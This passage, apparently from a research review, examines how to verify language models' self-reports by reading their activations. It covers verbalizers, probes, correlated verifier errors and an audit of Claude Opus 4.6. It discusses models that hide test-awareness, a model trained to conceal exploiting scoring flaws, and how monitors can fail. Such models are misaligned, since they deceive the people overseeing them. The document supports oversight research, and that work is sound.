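*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) helps separate these explanations because it asks for descriptions of features, as Li, Guo and colleagues did, but trains adapters separately from the verbalizer. The adapters mapped feature directions from Gemma models with 1 and 4 billion parameters into the coordinates of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, whose verbalizer stayed unchanged. That verbalizer described the smallest model's features better than one built from the smallest model itself, but it gave no improvement for the 4-billion-parameter model. Cross-reading can therefore also work well for describing features, at least within a model family and with a much stronger verbalizer.

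Nobody seems to have varied the question, the alignment training and the adapter one at a time for models from different developers. The fitted map for Llama-3.1-70B is the clearest evidence about any of them, and it suggests that alignment training is important. How much the question and the adapter matter is unknown.

### An advantage that follows from the architecture

Li, Guo and colleagues describe their results as evidence that models have privileged access to their own internals. Singh and colleagues accept that models are better at explaining their own activations but think this "follows from the architecture". A model computes in its own coordinates, while any other model needs extra alignment to use the same activations. They see no reason to infer a separate process by which the model observes itself.

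The calm-and-alarm models show that a verbalizer can have this advantage just by sharing the model's coordinates. Model A stores alarm as (0, 1). Model B, the rotated copy, stores calm as (0, 2) and alarm as (−1, 0). If someone feeds A's alarm directly into a verbalizer made from B, the verbalizer will read it as weak calm. A verbalizer made from A will read it correctly. But A isn't observing itself any better than B could, and B's verbalizer will also read the alarm correctly once someone fits the rotation.

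This explanation fits the results on features and full activations well. It accounts for the success of Llama-3-8B, which isn't the target but has nearly the same coordinates, and for the improvement from fitting Π. It doesn't account for the hint experiment, where there were no activations to translate. The copy's advantage there more likely comes from giving the same answers as the target. Singh and colleagues don't count that kind of self-simulation as introspection either.

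Lindsey similarly thinks the earlier work on self-prediction shows that models can model themselves better than they model others, because they have access to their own learned abstractions, but not that they are explicitly aware of their own processing. Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually start a verbalizer from a copy of the target because this tends to work better, and suggest that the target already has much of what it needs to interpret its own activations. Taking the negative results into account too, they conclude that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but is neither universal nor reliable.

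Developers can build a verifier without settling the dispute over the word "introspection." If a model reads its own activations better because it shares their coordinate system, a different model loses some accuracy in translating them, and better training to align the two models' representations may reduce that loss. If the advantage comes from behaving like the target, developers can recover much of it by running the reporter again under changed conditions.

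### What a different model costs a verifier

None of these experiments shows a barrier to one model reading another's activations. In principle, an invertible matrix can translate an activation without losing information, and when the verbalizer is narrower than the reporter, an adapter can spread the activation over several vectors. Neither study tested whether a gap between equally capable verbalizers stays the same no matter how much alignment training the cross-reader receives, which would be evidence of a barrier.

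They don't show that the gap can be closed completely either. Even after its map had been fitted, the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 16 points below the target's copy on full activations. A verbalizer may also lack the concept it needs, in which case a better map won't help. The alignment training so far has used ordinary text, so it may have improved the translation of topics and names but done little for moods, doubts or injected thoughts.

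Injecting known concepts would measure how often a cross-reader misses states that a self-reader detects. Developers could train a self-reader and a cross-reader of similar ability on ordinary text, inject "bread" into the reporter while it reads about something else, and compare how often each reader mentions bread with and without the injection. If the cross-reader misses it, they could add other injected concepts to the adapter's training and test on bread again. An improvement would suggest that the adapter had been discarding such states, and that the second model could read them once the adapter preserved them.

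Despite this drawback, a different model has one clear advantage. Anthropic's autoencoder for the Claude model with the hidden motive may have supplied the supposed flaws in the scoring systems from its own memory. A verbalizer from another developer wouldn't have learned about those flaws, so it would probably be less likely to mention them. But if it did, and the adapter's training hadn't taught it to connect the activations with those flaws, the information would almost certainly have come from the reporter's activations.

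## Checking a report from end to end, and how the errors add up

Suppose a model has been discussing the weather with a user and, when asked, says it is thinking of bread. A verifier could check this report with a probe, a shared dictionary or a verbalizer, but any of them could be wrong. The controls in existing studies suggest how developers could combine such readings with other evidence. The procedure below is a synthesis of those studies, since none seems to have applied all of it to a single self-report.

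### A procedure for one report

Developers would start by saving the conversation, the exact question and answer, and the reporter's activations from before the question. They would split the answer into separate claims, such as "I am thinking of bread" and "the rain reminded me of toast". They should also decide in advance what reading of the activations will count as confirmation, because anyone who searches several hundred descriptions for bread will probably find a match.

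Next they test how well the verifier works on this reporter. They inject the concept of bread into some conversations, run others as shams, and measure the verifier's hit rate, H, and false-alarm rate, F. Ferrara recommends also injecting random directions that disturb the model's output as much as the bread injection does. A random direction matched only in length usually disturbs the output less, which makes it too easy for a verifier to look as if it recognises bread in particular. Matching the disturbance is hard, though, and Ferrara managed it in only one of eight models.

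Some shams should contain false reports that the reporter was told to make, and others should be conversations that might mislead both models. For example, if the user's story mentions a bakery, the verifier may make the same mistake as the reporter, even if it does well on ordinary shams.

The verifier can then read the saved activations without seeing the reporter's answer, while a text-only observer tries to predict the state from the same conversation. Ferrara proposes three observers: an unaltered copy of the reporter, a stronger model, and a classifier trained on the visible outputs. Ferrara's experiments used only the copy, which was enough because the models' reports didn't beat even that observer. To show that their verifier reads more than the text, developers would need it to beat all three.

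The last step is to change the state, for example by removing the bread direction from the activations, and then repeat both the question and the reading.

| | Report changes | Report stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading changes** | The report depends on something the verifier can read | The report probably comes from the text, from habit or from another copy of the information |
| **Reading stays the same** | The report depends on something the verifier misses | The intervention may have failed |

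The direction should come from outside the verifier, because changing a direction taken from the verifier will automatically change the verifier's reading. If developers add a concept instead of removing one, they can follow Ferrara's design and stop the injection before the question, since a continuing injection can alter how the model understands the question. Weak injections are also worth trying. If the model reports an injection that has no measurable effect on its other output, it can't have noticed the injection by reading that output.

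### Numeric ratings and probe readings

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, carried out several of these steps. Llama 3.2 3B held 40 conversations of ten turns each with a simulated user. After every turn, the researchers asked the model to rate its happiness, interest, focus or impulsivity from 0 to 9, then removed the question before the conversation continued. They compared each rating with a probe reading taken before the question, which gave 400 pairs for each state.

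The ratings that the model printed were nearly useless, because it kept repeating the same few numbers. Martorell and Bianchi therefore used the probabilities it gave to all ten digits:

expected rating = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 9 × P(9)

A model that gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40% prints "7", but its expected rating is 7.4. If the expected rating falls to 7.1, the printed answer stays the same. The expected ratings rose and fell with the probe readings, with rank correlations from 0.40 for focus to 0.76 for interest. When the researchers replaced the probes with random directions, the correlations were between −0.11 and 0.17. Steering the model along a probe's direction also moved the matching rating the right way for all four states. Only the change in the rating was informative, because adding a probe's direction necessarily changes that probe's reading.

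The results for Llama 3.1 8B were more extreme, with correlations of 0.93 for happiness and 0.96 for interest, but only 0.07 for impulsivity and −0.23 for focus. Steering along the impulsivity direction moved the rating the wrong way. Martorell and Bianchi suggest that either the probe was poor or the model couldn't report the state reliably. A verifier faces the same ambiguity whenever a report and a probe reading disagree, so it needs planted states that don't depend on the probe.

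It is also unclear how far the good results generalise. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the reading before the question explained 12% to 54% of the variation in ratings. In *Don't Ask*, by the same researchers, the reading explained 2.0% of the variation, even where readings and ratings were reliably related. Developers would have to measure the relationship again for each reporter.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

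The most realistic case is Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during it than in real use, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, to look for suspicions of being tested that the model hadn't mentioned. They were checking for omissions rather than checking the model's answer to a direct question.

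For each transcript, the researchers took descriptions of 50 random tokens from the model's responses. Another model judged whether each description showed awareness of a test, and one such description was enough to flag the transcript. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge 97% of the time.

The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. The rate was below 1% for ordinary conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to train on. The method also flagged two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the company's coding tool. Both were about designing evaluations, so the descriptions may sometimes reflect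 talk about tests rather than a belief that one is taking place.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not observe what the model believed, so they changed things that should affect that belief. They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The flagged share fell or stayed the same on all 11, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

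They also steered the model with a direction taken from prompts that said it was being tested. Steering toward this direction raised the flagged share on six evaluations, and steering away lowered it. That could just mean the verbalizer recognised the concept of testing. But in three alignment tests, steering away also reduced how often the model itself voiced suspicion, which is better evidence because the reading and the model's own words changed together.

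The method did worst on a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer. There, the model voiced suspicion more often than suspicion showed up in the descriptions. The descriptions covered only fifty tokens of a response several thousand tokens long, but even those of tokens right beside the model's statement didn't mention a test. A verifier relying on this method would have rejected some reports that were probably true.

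Reading more tokens per transcript would catch more true cases but also increase false alarms. If descriptions wrongly mentioned a test for one token in 1,000, and these errors were independent, reading 50 tokens would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). With one error in 100 tokens, it would wrongly flag almost 40%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the share of flagged transcripts to compare conditions, not to estimate the probability that the model suspects a test.

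Elsewhere in the audit, other methods supported the descriptions. In one case, the researchers rigged a code tool to return 492 when the correct sum was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that answer. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each dictionary feature contributed to the output, also showed the model giving more weight to its earlier answer. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the number, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

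In another case, an early version of the model sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or other languages. The descriptions showed it treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it switched. This led the researchers to look for faulty training examples, and they found prompts translated into English paired with replies left in the original language. Training records are useful evidence because they don't depend on the verbalizer.

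### An automated auditor

In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' hidden-motive experiment, an AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did the whole investigation. The target had learned to conceal that it was exploiting supposed flaws in the scoring systems. The auditor could question the target and read descriptions of its activations. In a typical success, the auditor got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions across the reply, and found the behaviour labelled as a known flaw in the scoring systems.

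The auditor still missed the motive in most attempts, and the descriptions differed by layer. Those from just before the middle of the network mentioned the scoring systems. Those from two-thirds of the way up mentioned particular habits but not the motive behind them, so an auditor reading only that layer would have had little evidence of what the target was concealing.

How much the descriptions helped also depended on what other evidence the auditor had. When it could search only the early training data, which included documents about the supposed flaws, it often found the answer there, and the descriptions didn't help. Similarly, if the reporter's training records explain its answer, searching them may be an easier and more reliable way to verify a self-report than reading activations.

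### What one confirmation is worth

Suppose that a self-report has a 30% chance of being true before anyone checks it. The verifier confirms 80% of true reports and 10% of false ones. Out of 1,000 such reports, 300 are true and 700 are false. The verifier confirms 240 of the true reports and 70 of the false ones, so a confirmed report has a 240/310, or 77%, chance of being true. In general,

chance after confirmation = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

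where p is the chance before the check. If the verifier doesn't confirm the report, the chance falls to 60/690, or about 9%.

A second verifier with the same rates but independent errors would confirm 192 of the 240 true reports and 7 of the 70 false ones. A report that both confirm would have a 96% chance of being true. A second verifier that makes exactly the same mistakes would confirm all 310 reports, and the chance would stay at 77%. Most pairs of verifiers probably fall between these extremes. The figures in the table are for a second verifier that repeats the first one's verdict in some share of cases and judges independently in the rest.

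| Share of verdicts repeated | Chance that a report is true if both confirm it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 96% |
| 10% | 94% |
| 25% | 90% |
| 50% | 85% |
| 100% | 77% |

These figures depend on the verifier's rates, which developers have to estimate. If the verifier gives 10 false alarms in 100 sham runs, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. After one confirmation, the chance that the report is correct would then be between 66% and 87%.

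The verifier may confirm the reporter's actual mistakes more often than it confirms ordinary shams, perhaps because the same clues in the conversation mislead both models. If it has a 10% false-alarm rate on ordinary shams but confirms half of the actual mistakes, it would confirm 350 of the 700 false reports, and a confirmed report would have only a 41% chance of being true.

Misses at each step inside the verifier can also add up. A state might have to survive translation, activate the right feature and then appear in a written description. If each step works 90% of the time and the failures are independent, the verifier detects about 73% of true cases. Developers should therefore measure the hit rate of the complete verifier, because each part can test well on its own even when the whole misses many cases.

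### Evidence that models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, each question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would pick the same one a third of the time by chance. They did so about 60% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, such pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

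Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A developer could therefore choose two verifiers from different companies and still get almost the same errors.

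Shared mistakes also make a model a more lenient judge. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, the judge accepted wrong answers that matched its own. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring each model-judge pair's errors against known answers.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance, so raw agreement exaggerates how alike they are. The measure is

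similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. Observed agreement takes account of the probability that each model gives every option, so choosing different wrong answers counts as disagreement.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the test. The researchers also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

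Both studies are about answers to questions, so they don't show how often two verifiers would misread the same activation. Kim and colleagues' 60% can't go into the calculation above either, because two wrong yes-or-no verdicts on the same report always match. Developers need to know how often the second verifier is wrong when the first is, which they can measure by running both on the same planted states and shams. If two verifiers each give false alarms on 10% of shams and their errors are independent, both should give false alarms on about 1%. If both do so on 5%, the second verifier repeats half of the first one's false alarms.

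### Similar readers and independent witnesses

Choosing a verifier therefore involves a trade-off. A model similar to the reporter can read its activations more easily, but its errors are less independent of the reporter's. Li, Guo and colleagues' Qwen verbalizer scored less than half as well on full activations as a copy of the target did, but a weak reader can still be valuable if its errors are independent.

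In the earlier example, suppose the second verifier is unrelated to the first and confirms only 40% of true reports, with the same 10% false-alarm rate. It would confirm 96 of the 240 true reports and 7 of the 70 false ones, so a report that both verifiers confirm would have a 93% chance of being true. That chance would be only 85% with a closely related verifier that has the original 80% hit rate but repeats half of the first one's verdicts. However, the unrelated verifier would fail to confirm 144 of the 240 true reports, compared with 24 for the related one. The unrelated verifier would therefore be the better choice only when accepting a false report does much more harm than missing a true one.

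Using different models isn't enough if they rely on the same evidence. Two unrelated verbalizers could both infer bread from a mention of a bakery. Combining one reading with a different kind of test, such as removing the state and asking the model again, would probably be better. The reporting model can also partly influence its own activations, so no reading of them is completely independent of it.

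### Who checks the verifier

In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' work, Claude models did most of the checking. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the descriptions that started the verbalizer's training, Sonnet 4.6 conducted the automated audits, and Opus 4.6 graded the auditor's reports. Given Kim and colleagues' results, some mistakes could pass through several of these stages unnoticed. Adding another model to check Opus 4.6's grades would raise the same problem.

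The checking has to end with cases where people already know the answer. The researchers graded 22 of the auditor's reports by hand and adjusted the grading instructions until the grading model's judgments matched theirs. Planted states provide more cases with known answers. The people who plant them ideally did not build the verifier, and they should keep some of the states secret until the final test.

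This is a job for outside assessors, but they would need permission to record and change activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. With that access, METR could compare a model's answer with its written reasoning, but could not look for a state that the reasoning omits.

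Access has widened since then. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that assessors should have the same access as employees, because tests of a finished model can't catch problems that arise earlier in development. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company began giving a METR team "employee-like access" in October 2026. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

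In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at the company, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Among other things, they will study whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about undermining its own oversight. Transluce's staff have a narrower task, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

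Even an assessor with good access may not be able to publish the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted material. For self-reports, a company could keep the activations secret but let assessors publish the verifier's hit and false-alarm rates, the number of planted states and shams behind them, and how often two verifiers made the same mistake. Outsiders could then work out how strongly a confirmation supports a report.
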